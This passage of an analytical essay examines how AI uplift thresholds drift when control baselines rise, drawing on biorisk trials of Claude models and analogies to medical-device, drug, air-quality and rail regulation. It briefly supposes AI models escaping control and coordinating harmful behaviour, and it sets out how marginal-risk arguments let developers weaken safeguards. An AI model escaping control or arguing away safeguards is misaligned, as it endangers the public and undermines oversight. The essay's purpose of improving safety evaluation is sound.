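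Controls who are used to AI can also be weaker than the novices of 2021. A student who normally asks a chatbot may have little practice searching through papers, which would inflate the measured uplift. Controls also know they don't have a chatbot, because there is no placebo for one. In the laboratory trial, they grew more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while the people who had one grew less convinced. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is little sign that the controls gave up.

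Researchers can't recreate the tools of 2021 exactly. They can switch off AI summaries and block chatbots, but search engines now rank a different collection of pages, and some of the old ones are gone. Even with a perfect copy of the 2021 internet, participants would still have spent years using AI.

Whether AI use in the control group is a flaw depends on the framework's baseline. Under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, it is contamination. Under Microsoft's baseline of currently available tools, a control group without AI is flawed, because novices today can download an open-weight model. A trial with three groups (no AI, existing AI and the new model) could measure uplift against both baselines, but it would need more participants.

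### The ceiling on ratios

An uplift ratio cannot exceed one divided by the control score. In the Opus 4 trial, the control score was high enough that this limit fell below Anthropic's fivefold threshold. The table applies Anthropic's thresholds, 2.8× for acceptable risk and 5× for significant additional risk, to other control scores.

| Control score | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for 2.8× | Score needed for 5× |
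|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 16% | 6.3 | 45% | 80% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | Impossible |
| 34% | 2.9 | 95% | Impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

Once controls score above about 36%, the risk would count as acceptable even if every assisted participant got a perfect score. In the laboratory trial, 55% of controls succeeded at growing cells, so no model could have raised the success rate on that task to more than about 1.8 times the control rate. The observed ratio was 1.25.

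Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, avoids the ceiling if it refers to the assisted group's score. The earlier card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes that reading much more likely, because in it Anthropic treated an average score of 80% in the assisted group as the sign of a dangerous model. If so, the 80% score is the easier of the two tests whenever controls score above 16%. The controls scored 25%, so the upper threshold was in effect a fixed score of 80%, and Opus 4 was 17 points short of it.

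How researchers calculate the ratio also matters. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, although 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The larger figure appears to be an odds ratio. The odds of success are the share who succeed divided by the share who fail, and a ratio of odds has no upper limit. A control score of 25% means odds of one to three, so a score of 62.5% is enough to multiply the odds by five.

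Measured by odds, the Opus 4 group, at 63%, would have just crossed a fivefold threshold. A "5×" threshold is therefore incomplete until a company says what it multiplies. The result does not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, because odds make less sense for scores on a plan than for shares of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify the study design or the quantity that researchers estimate.

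Ratios are also unreliable at the other extreme. If no one in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite as soon as one assisted person does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it may be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, the chance that all eight members of a control group fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

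### When only the control group improves

Suppose that 60% of novices succeed with a new model, and that the researchers repeat the trial with three different control groups.

| Control group's tools | Control success | Success with the new model | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without AI | 15% | 60% | 45 points | 4.0 |
| Search with AI answers | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 |
| Last year's chatbot | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 |

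The assisted group does equally well in all three trials, because the new model already provides whatever the better search engine or the older chatbot would have added. An attacker with the new model is equally dangerous in each, but the measured uplift falls from 4× in the first trial to 1.2× in the last.

Something similar happened by accident in the study by Zhang and colleagues. For one long virology task, they gave everyone, including controls, the published paper containing the key method. Controls scored 58% and novices with AI scored 53%, making this the only one of eight sets of tasks on which AI did not help. The researchers suspect that the paper already covered the part of the work where a model helps most. But they also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so this explanation is uncertain.

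The Opus 4.5 virology trial fell just below its 2× warning level partly because of a strong control group. Both groups had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic says the extra time raised the control score. If the Opus 4.5 controls had averaged 33% instead of about 34%, the uplift would have exceeded 2×. Against the weaker controls from the Opus 4 trial, it would have been about 2.4×. That comparison would be unfair because the assisted group also had extra time, but it shows how much the uplift figure depends on the scores of a small control group.

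The Mythos Preview trial supports the same conclusion. *RSP Evaluations* reports average scores ranging from 27% for controls to 68% for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The top score is almost the same as the 67% for Opus 4.5, but it is about 2.5 times the control score, compared with 1.97 times in the Opus 4.5 trial.

### Substitutes for a clean control group

Instead of recruiting a new control group, researchers can reuse one from before AI was widespread, whose results don't improve as the tools do. Anthropic has such a baseline for 33 questions about biological weapons, which novices, people with relevant degrees and specialists with PhDs answered in the summer of 2024. The company would treat the threshold as reached if a model matched or beat the specialists on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat the specialists on 17 of the 33, and two earlier Claude models did so on 18.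 Anthropic doubts that the results are reliable, because people marked the answers by hand.

Results from an old control group are hard to compare with those of new participants if the time limit, the type of people recruited or the marking scheme has changed. Graders can re-mark stored answers under a new scheme, but researchers cannot go back and give the 2024 participants two more days. Chatbots were also common by the summer of 2024, so that baseline already differs from a world without AI.

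Test questions cost less than a trial and let a company compare a model's score with that of human specialists. This works until the model passes the specialists. On a set of virology questions where experts average 22%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored higher than the experts, and Opus 4.5 scored 48%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that models had come close to the top score on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. Once models pass the specialists, companies need another way to show that a model is safe, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* points out.

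The human scores can also be unreliable. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and found that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from test scores. Researchers would fit an equation to models that have been through trials,

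U ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …,

and use it to estimate the uplift U of a new model, running a full trial only when the estimate is high. The equation would need many trials that used the same control conditions, and so far there are few. The laboratory trial is also a warning: its participants had models that beat virologists on written questions, and the models still did not help significantly more of them to finish.

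Experts can also judge uplift directly. For Opus 4, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and reported whether releasing it without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. Experts can imagine how a novice from 2021 would perform, while a trial can't recruit one. But experts can be badly wrong about novices. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants who finished, from 12% of controls to 27% of the assisted group. Both predicted percentages were too high.

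Such judgements may get worse over time because of personal amnesia, which Papworth and colleagues described in conservation. A biologist who has worked with AI for several years may forget how long novices used to be stuck without it. The results of the internet-only group in OpenAI's first study are one of the few records to check such memories against, though that group only wrote answers and did no laboratory work.

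## Does a rising baseline make thresholds more permissive?

If a company keeps giving its control group the newest tools, each new model may show only a small gain while the models on the market become far more dangerous. Chen and Alaga raised this problem in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. The argument depends on five premises.

1. The baseline includes AI models that are already on the market.
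2. The company updates the baseline as stronger models appear.
3. The margin stays the same.
4. Each new model beats the updated baseline by less than the margin.
5. The harm people can do depends on how capable the best available model is, not on how far it stands above the last one.

If all five premises are true, total risk can keep rising without the trigger ever firing. The seven models in the earlier example raised novices' success from 5% to 47% this way, in steps of less than 10 percentage points. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

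The first two depend on a framework's wording. They are true of Microsoft's comparison with current tools and false of OpenAI's 2021 baseline, although a trial can accidentally make them true if the control group's search engine gives AI-written answers. The third is hard to check because most companies describe their margins with adjectives instead of numbers. A reviewer used to strong models may want a bigger gain before calling it "significant", which would loosen the threshold for a second reason.

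Anthropic's virology trials give a rough idea of how large the steps in premise 4 are. Experts averaged 40% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50% with Opus 4 and 67% with Opus 4.5. Both steps would have reached a threshold set 10 points above the previous listed model's score, but neither would have reached one set at double that score, since the scores rose by factors of only 1.25 and 1.34. The last group also had four days instead of two, which exaggerates its gain, and Anthropic released other models in between, so the steps from one release to the next were probably smaller. Whether premise 4 is true depends on the margin and on how often a company releases models.

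### Risk creep and the race to the bottom

The Frontier Model Forum calls the slow version of this problem "risk creep", in which several models each add too little to cross a threshold, but the additions compound. Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic, because each company can reasonably judge its own contribution to be small and nobody notices the total. They expect a gradual rise to provoke a slower public backlash than a sudden one, though researchers or journalists might still spot the trend.

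Their other scenario, a "race to the bottom", is faster and doesn't need small steps. In the earlier example of three companies with equally capable models, the first to drop its safeguards raises novices' success from 12% to 38%. That adds 26 points, far more than a 10-point margin allows, but the company may have no such rule or may ignore it. Either of the other two can then drop its safeguards and add nothing by this measure, because the baseline has already risen to 38%.

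The baseline can rise before any new model is released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers a company that includes in its baseline the models it expects its competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it believes the others will. Anthropic's policy allowed something close to this before 2026, since the company could lower its safeguards if a rival was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

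### Adding up small risks

Suppose each model on the market has a small chance, e, of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that N models cause none is (1 − e)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

The table shows what happens if e is 1%.

| Number of models | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
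| 10 | 9.6% | 0.91 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.61 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 points |

A company that accepts any model adding less than 2 points would accept all 100. The models are all equally dangerous, but the last column shows that each one adds less to the total than the one before, because some of the catastrophes it might cause would have happened anyway. A marginal-risk rule is therefore easiest to satisfy when the existing risk is highest.

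The effect is easier to see with larger risks. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first adds 80 percentage points of risk, the second 16 and the third only 3.2. A threshold that allows 5 points of added risk would let the third developer pass, even though the total chance of catastrophe would then be above 99%.

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Developers use similar methods, so one hidden flaw could affect every model. If all the models fail together or not at all, a hundred of them are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. N also doesn't have to grow with every release, since companies retire old hosted models when they launch new ones. It does grow with open-weight releases, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

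For misuse, the total depends on whether models substitute for each other. If every attacker uses the best model available, a second model of the same strength adds nothing to the total. The formula fits accidents better, since each system can go wrong on its own.

### When a dangerous capability is already available

Defenders of a rolling baseline usually reject premise 5 for the individual company. They argue that if anyone can download a model that gives the same help, one developer's restraint hardly changes what attackers can do.

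Williams and colleagues argue that at least three conditions must hold for misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, even if the two companies' models are equally capable.

| Condition | Their judgement | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's model | Questionable | They may use a famous model without realising that a riskier one exists |
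| Attackers can easily switch to it | Questionable, though switching is probably easy in most cases | Some models need a lot of computing power or are hard to set up |
| Two models together are no more useful than one | Unlikely | Different models have different strengths |

Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers. A rival's unprotected model gives anyone who uses it a 38% chance of success, while an equally capable model from a more careful company gives a 12% chance because of its safeguards. If 70 attackers know about the rival's model and can switch to it, and the other 30 use the careful company's model, about 30 of the 100 succeed. If the careful company then drops its safeguards, all 100 have a 38% chance and 38 succeed. If the 70 can also combine the two models to raise their chance to 45%, about 43 succeed.

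The company's decision therefore adds between 8 and 13 successful attacks in this example, although its model is no more capable than its rival's. It adds none only if every attacker would have switched and combining the models gives no benefit. These conditions may nearly hold for a determined group with expert advice, but they are less likely to hold for the novices that many thresholds describe.

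The defence is weaker still for harms that don't depend on an attacker choosing a model. Williams and colleagues expect accidents to increase with the number of people exposed, for example when models give bad health advice or help someone attempt suicide. A person harmed by one company's chatbot might not have used another's instead. Models that escape control are a greater worry, because several of them could exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

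A company that lowers its safeguards may also find it harder to defend itself in court, because it can't easily argue that a danger was unforeseeable if it had already recognised that danger and added a protection against it. Williams and colleagues raise this as a possible concern and don't offer a full legal analysis.

Even when all three conditions hold, they show only that one company cannot reduce the risk alone. In the example with three companies, if all have dropped their safeguards, each can correctly say that restoring its own would change little, but if all three restored them, novices' success rate would fall from 38% to 12%. The defence is a good reason for a company to want rules that also bind its rivals, but it doesn't make the higher level of risk acceptable.

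### When defences improve

Another way to reject premise 5 is to point out that harm depends on defences as well as on capability. Let C be the share of novices who could succeed with the best model, and s the share of those successes that defences such as DNA screening would prevent. The share who succeed in the end is

C × (1 − s).

Suppose a society is willing to accept a 15% success rate. Model 5 in the earlier example has C at 30%, so defences must stop half of the successes to reach that level. Model 7 has C at 47%, so defences must stop about 68%. If they do, a threshold set at 15% when there were no defences has become too strict, because developers would have to pay for safeguards against a danger that others have already contained.

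This is a good objection to a fixed baseline, but it doesn't justify using current tools as the baseline. That baseline rises from 5% to 47% whether defences stop 68% of attempts or none. It measures what attackers can get, so it has the right effect only if defences happen to improve at the same pace.

Defenses may improve at very different speeds in different fields. Software owners can often repair a flaw within weeks, and they can use the same AI models to find it, so a fixed test built from software flaws known in 2023 will overstate what a model can do to well-maintained systems. Preparing for an unfamiliar disease takes much longer, because someone has to develop, make and distribute a vaccine or treatment.

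The Frontier Model Forum also says that companies can revise thresholds as society's tolerance for AI risk changes. This needs more care than revising them for better defences such as screening, because greater tolerance doesn't reduce the harm. People may accept more risk because they have seen the benefits and think the risk is worth taking, but they may also accept it simply because they have got used to it, as in Pauly's shifting baseline syndrome.

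### When every model is above the line

In the seven-model example, the trigger with a fixed baseline fires for model 3 and every model after it, so it doesn't distinguish a model that helps 17% of novices succeed from one that helps 47%. A marine heatwave index has the same problem if most of the ocean is in a permanent heatwave. People may also stop paying attention to an alarm that is always on.

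The trigger still works, though, because it shows that all these models need safeguards. A developer should not be able to remove its safeguards on the grounds that its competitors' models need them too. To tell the models apart, a company can add higher thresholds with stronger responses. OpenAI has a Critical level above its High level, and New Zealand's fisheries standard has a hard limit below its soft one. Rolling comparisons can also help a company decide which models to test first.

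A permanently triggered rule does have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could hold back companies whose competitors take fewer precautions, and that developers may not be able to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for dropping its general promise to pause. A fixed baseline can therefore become permissive in one large step, when a company abandons or resets it, rather than in many small ones. Outsiders are more likely to notice the large step because the company has to change its text, whereas a rolling baseline loosens without any change to the text.

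### A fixed number can drift too

An absolute threshold is only as stable as the quantity it measures. Lawmakers often use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability because a company can count operations before any testing. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the term "frontier model" only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations becomes more permissive as algorithms improve, because developers can build more capable models without crossing it. If better algorithms get three times as much out of each operation every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. After two years, a developer can therefore stay just under the threshold with a model that would originally have needed almost 9 × 10²⁶.

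Thresholds based on proxies can also become too strict. Models now match or beat specialists on many written biology tests, but mid-2025 models did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the main tasks in the laboratory trial. Models would have crossed a threshold set at the specialists' score before they gave much practical help.

So a fixed baseline doesn't guarantee a fixed level of risk. A regulator can correct a compute threshold by finding a better measure of capability, but a threshold that uses current models as its baseline would loosen even if the regulator could measure capability perfectly.

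### Medical devices approved by resemblance

Regulators in other fields have long compared new products with earlier ones. In the United States, most new medical devices that need review (about 98%, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*) reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate, and usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. Shapiro defends the process as the right one for most devices.

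The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, when Congress created the system. A 1990 law explicitly allowed manufacturers to use later devices as predicates too, so the baseline could move forward. A new device could resemble one cleared a few years earlier, which resembled one before that, and so on back to 1976.

In theory this chain should not lead to worse devices. Shapiro explains that a new device must be at least as safe and effective as its predicate. If every device in a chain meets that standard, the last is at least as safe as the first. The last device can still be unsafe if the first one was, or if reviewers miss an important difference.

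The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to examine the process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), found that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the individual devices on sale in 1976. It also found that reviewers rarely rejected a device for being too different. Between 2005 and 2007, about 15% of submissions for moderate- and high-risk devices involved new technological features, and the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent to a predicate. The report concluded that the process could not become a test of safety as long as a device could be cleared for resembling any previously cleared device, and recommended replacing the process.

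The best-known failure was a hip implant called the ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it worldwide that year.

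According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the ASR XL's chain of predicates ended in three metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients so often needed repeat operations. The ASR XL also took three features from different predicates that nobody had combined before. Each comparison looked reasonable, but none tested the three features together.

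An AI developer could make the same mistake. A new model might know no more biology than one earlier model, plan long tasks no better than another, and operate laboratory software no better than a third. If the developer compared each ability with a different earlier model, it would find nothing new, even though no earlier model could do all three.

One bad implant doesn't show how common the problem is. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) covers all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The predicates they cited had entered the market only about 4.5 years earlier on average, yet 97% of the 400 predicates in the full network descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from meshes that manufacturers had recalled for design or material faults. Those 12 didn't necessarily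 have the same faults, since later designs may have removed them.

Researchers call the gradual change "predicate creep". Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for it in the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si. They found 50 devices in 15 FDA product categories, including ordinary surgical instruments, freezing probes and an operating-table accessory. The robot had something in common with many of them but resembled few as a whole. This is good evidence that a chain of equivalence can lead to a very different product, though that product may be better.

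The evidence of overall harm is mixed. The Institute of Medicine committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis, but it found the available data too poor to judge the safety of these devices with confidence. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with full premarket approval, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. Full approval is mainly for the riskiest devices, so this comparison cannot settle the matter.

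### Drug trials and "bio-creep"

The FDA's rule for devices is meant to allow no decline in safety. Some drug trials allow a small loss of benefit, so they are closer to an AI threshold with a margin. When an effective treatment exists, doctors usually consider it unethical to give patients a placebo instead, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. In these non-inferiority trials, they accept the new drug if it is not worse by more than a set margin.

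A new drug may be slightly less effective than the old one but easier to take or safer. If it becomes the comparator for the next drug, effectiveness could decline with each trial, which statisticians call "bio-creep". Suppose each new drug has to keep at least half the benefit of the one before, and each keeps exactly half. The third new drug then gives patients one-eighth of the original benefit, although every drug met the standard.

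Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated successive trials to find out when bio-creep happens. Each run began with a placebo trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half the comparator's benefit. The researchers varied how good the new drugs were, how they chose the comparator and how they handled uncertainty, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

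Bio-creep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from trial to trial. Researchers running a non-inferiority trial normally assume that the comparator still works as well as it did against placebo. In some simulations that assumption failed, for example because the share of patients who could respond to any of the drugs fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. If the comparator barely works in the patients being tested, a useless new drug can look nearly as good.

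Two features of the simulated trials help explain why bio-creep was otherwise rare. The baseline was usually the approved drug with the largest estimated benefit, so a slightly worse drug could be approved without becoming the next baseline. The statistical test also accounted for uncertainty about the old drug. Everson-Stewart and Emerson give the example of pemetrexed, a lung-cancer drug that researchers compared with an older one, docetaxel. Because the evidence on docetaxel was imprecise, their method would require pemetrexed to look about 1% better in the trial to show that it was not unacceptably worse.

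Comparing a new drug with the best approved one keeps the medical standard high, but if AI companies compare each model with the most capable one available, they raise the level of danger that counts as normal. Uncertainty also tends to favour approval of AI models. If a small trial finds no significant difference between two groups of novices, a company may read that as evidence that the model adds little, while a non-inferiority trial with the same result would often fail to show that a new drug was good enough.

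In the simulations, some new drugs were better than the old ones and some were worse. AI developers, however, try to make every model more capable, and general improvements often bring dangerous abilities with them. Dangerous abilities therefore mostly increase from one model to the next, which makes accumulation more likely than in the drug simulations.

Gains measured against different baselines cannot always be added. Suppose model A adds 12 points over no AI in one trial, and model B adds 8 points over model A in another trial two years later. A company could add these and report that model B adds 20 points over no AI. That sum is reliable only if model A helped people as much in the second trial as in the first. If the second trial used a harder task or recruited novices who already knew how to use chatbots, the two gains are not comparable.

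*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups look alike, and in these trials similarity counts as success. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot contaminate an uplift study in the same way.

In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) studied the margins of 174 real trials. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments were at least slightly worse than the existing ones, then simulated each trial to see how many of the worse ones it would accept. On average, 52% of the accepted treatments were worse, so the simulated trials filtered out some poor treatments but not enough to prevent a decline. When they assumed 50% instead, the figure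 fell to 36%. These results show what the margins would allow, not that treatments actually got worse. A generous margin can also lower the standard in a single trial, without a chain of them.

Doctors still worry about bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* discusses it for drugs that prevent migraine, where several similar products compete. If researchers compare each drug only with another active drug, nobody checks whether these drugs still work better than a placebo. Similarly, an uplift trial without a no-AI group doesn't test whether people do better with AI than without it.

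### How far the comparison with fisheries holds

A rising baseline makes an AI uplift threshold more permissive, just as a falling baseline does for a fisheries rule. A fisheries rule requires action when the stock falls too far below its baseline. Fishing shrinks the stock, so if managers reset the baseline to the stock they inherit, it can fall further before they must act. An uplift threshold requires action when a model rises too far above its baseline. Each new model improves the tools that developers may later use as the baseline, and if they do, later models can be more capable before they cross the threshold.

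The comparison with fisheries holds better for the arithmetic of moving baselines than for the psychology. Pauly's argument is about people who have to judge from their own experience, and the study of English bird managers found little sign of the problem among professionals. The period before chatbots ended only a few years ago, and researchers have papers, recordings and some trial results from soon afterwards. Companies that let their baselines rise usually do so because they have chosen to compare their models with current tools, not because they have forgotten what things were like in 2021.

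AI companies can establish a past baseline more easily than fisheries scientists, who often have to reconstruct an unfished stock from old catches and ship's logs. An AI company can describe the tools of 2021 quite precisely, even if it can no longer find novices who have never used a chatbot.

Fisheries managers, on the other hand, judge the whole stock after all the boats have fished, not whether each boat makes a significant difference on its own. If 100 boats took turns and each removed 1% of the remaining fish, 63% of the stock would be gone, the same figure as for the 100 models above. Managers who judged one boat at a time would miss this loss, and an uplift threshold with a rolling baseline has the same problem because it is applied to one model at a time.

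Overfishing also hurts the people who do it. In the earlier model, boats that keep a stock at 180 tonnes land the same 59 tonnes a year as boats that keep it at 820 tonnes, but must catch nearly five times as large a share of the fish. That takes more time and fuel, and eventually some crews will stop. AI developers have no similar reason to stop, since a more capable model is usually easier to sell and most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

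Mistakes are also harder to undo in AI than in fisheries. If New Zealand's managers find that they set a limit too low, they can close the fishery, and many stocks will slowly grow back. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts, and the baseline of available tools may then fall. But if a developer releases a model's weights because the model adds only a little to what is available, and the total later proves too dangerous, the developer can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Better defences could still reduce the harm, but a baseline made up of available tools would not measure that reduction.

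## Rules that could limit drift

A threshold with a rolling baseline drifts because it limits each step and never the total. American air-quality law limits both.

### Increments under an absolute ceiling

The Clean Air Act sets national standards for the main air pollutants. With only those standards, factories could pollute places with much cleaner air right up to the national limit, so in 1977 Congress added a second limit for those places. Under the U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* section, a pollutant's concentration there may rise over a baseline by no more than a set amount, called an increment, and may never exceed the national standard.

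The increments for fine particles, which are at most 2.5 micrometres across, come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2010 rule *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers*. The figures are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Type of area | Allowed rise in the yearly average | Allowed rise over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, such as large national parks | 1 | 2 |
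| Class II, most other clean areas | 4 | 9 |
| Class III, where a state allows more growth | 8 | 18 |

The national limit on the yearly average was 15 at the time. In 2024 it fell from 12 to 9, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in June 2026, according to Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. If b is an area's baseline, i its increment and S the national standard, the most the air there may contain is

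min(b + i, S).

A Class II area with a baseline of 4 can therefore go up to 8. If the baseline is 7, the increment alone would allow 11, but the national standard limits it to 9. When the standard was 15, the same area could have reached 11.

The baseline is the concentration of a pollutant in an area when the first large polluter there applies for a permit. Later applicants share the same increment, or allowed rise above the baseline, instead of each getting a new one. Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, gives an example for coarser particles, which had an increment of 17. If the baseline is 20 and the concentration later reaches 30, the area has used 10 units and has 7 left for everyone who wants to build there.

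An AI regulator could copy this exactly, with a fixed baseline and one increment for all developers. In the seven-model example, a 5% baseline and a 10-point increment would require action from model 3 onwards. A looser version would keep the rolling baseline but add a ceiling of, say, 25%. Model 5 would then require action because 30% of novices succeed with it, although it is only 7 points above model 4.

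Stensvaag found that officials in the American programme rarely measured the baseline. Instead, they listed the emissions added since the baseline date and used computer models to estimate how those emissions affected the air. Under EPA's manual, permit writers did not need to determine the baseline concentration. Stensvaag found no published local ceiling in almost 30 years of official notices.

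EPA had reasons for this. Nobody can measure the pollution from a plant that has not been built, clean areas had few monitors, and readings there varied a lot by chance. Applicants also disliked having to monitor the air for a year before applying. But Stensvaag objects that the agency then used models to show that its models were right. His conclusions, which he calls impressionistic, come from laws, notices and court cases up to 2006.

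There are several ways around the limit:

- Small additions can escape the count. In the 2010 rule, a plant adding less than 0.3 to the yearly average in a Class II area could skip the full analysis of combined effects. Fourteen plants that each added 0.29 at the same spot would together use more than the whole increment of 4. EPA has since reassessed that figure.
- Officials can redraw an area. In Stensvaag's hypothetical example, Tennessee has one baseline date, 1995, until the state splits into smaller areas in 2004. One of them then gets a baseline date of 1999, so any pollution added there in the four years between becomes part of the baseline.
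- An applicant whose first model predicts a violation can try a more sophisticated one. This is reasonable if the first model was a deliberately cautious screen, but applicants have no reason to refine a model that lets them build.
- The president can approve a variance that lets a plant exceed the usual increments on some days, and under the U.S. Code no court can review the president's finding.

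Some exceptions don't weaken the rule. EPA's *Effective Permitting Tools for Fine Particulate Matter* (2025) explains that an applicant whose plant would break the national standard can pay for emission cuts at nearby plants. If the cuts are real, the air is no worse. An AI company might similarly pay for better screening of DNA orders, although it would be much harder to show that the screening offsets the risk added by its model.

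### Comparisons that only tighten

French law requires new tram, metro and similar systems to be at least as safe overall as existing ones ("globalement au moins équivalent"). Railway engineers call a nearly identical principle GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", overall at least as good).

France made this a legal duty for urban guided transport in 2003, according to STRMTG, the state service that oversees its safety. The current version, in the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), covers the safety of passengers, staff and third parties and takes account of how practice evolves. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains to builders how to demonstrate equivalence.

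Global Railway Review reports that GAMAB is also one of three ways to assess a significant change to a railway under a European method from 2009. A company can follow established codes of practice, compare the new system with a similar existing one (GAMAB), or, if neither is possible, estimate the risk directly.

If an existing tram line has 4 serious accidents per million kilometres, a new line may have no more than 4. If the new line has 3 and becomes the next reference, the line after that may have no more than 3. The permitted accident rate can therefore fall but never rise.

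An uplift threshold with a rolling baseline allows each model to be more dangerous than the last by up to the margin, whereas GAMAB allows no margin. GAMAB also becomes stricter as rail engineers reduce accidents, while a rolling baseline loosens the threshold as AI developers make models more capable, because dangerous abilities often improve too.

Developers could apply GAMAB to the danger that remains after safeguards, which would require safeguards to improve as models become more capable. If 38% of novices would succeed with an unprotected model and 12% succeed with its safeguards on, the safeguards stop about 68% of the successes. If 47% would succeed with an unprotected successor, its safeguards would have to stop about 74% to keep the success rate at 12%.

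Under GAMAB, a very safe network makes each new line more expensive, and if the expense prevents a line from opening, its passengers may drive instead, which is usually more dangerous. GAMAB also limits each system's accident rate rather than the total number of accidents, so twice as many trams with the same rate have twice as many accidents. And because safety only has to be equivalent overall, a builder can offset a new danger by reducing another. An AI company could similarly argue that stronger protection against cyberattacks makes up for weaker protection against biological weapons, though the victims would be different people.

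Much also depends on the choice of reference. A developer allowed to compare its model with the least protected one on the market would have an easy test, and the test can't be applied where nothing comparable exists. France has nonetheless extended the principle to a new technology. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) covers automated road vehicles that carry passengers or goods, for which ordinary vehicles are an obvious comparison.

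### Disclosure and approval

Companies can also allow comparisons with rivals but make them more visible and harder to approve. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Readers should then be able to see the absolute risk as well as the risk the model adds.

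Further duties apply if Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then explain:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors;
- how much the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

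The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

This requires little beyond staff time and some delay. Its weakness is that the company decides whether the comparison played a major or minor role. A comparison with rivals could also enter the ordinary assessment unnoticed. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not state the baseline. Someone could argue that users with access to a rival's model are already that likely to cause it. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis seems broad enough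 to cover this argument, but its staff would have to recognise the argument as marginal risk analysis.

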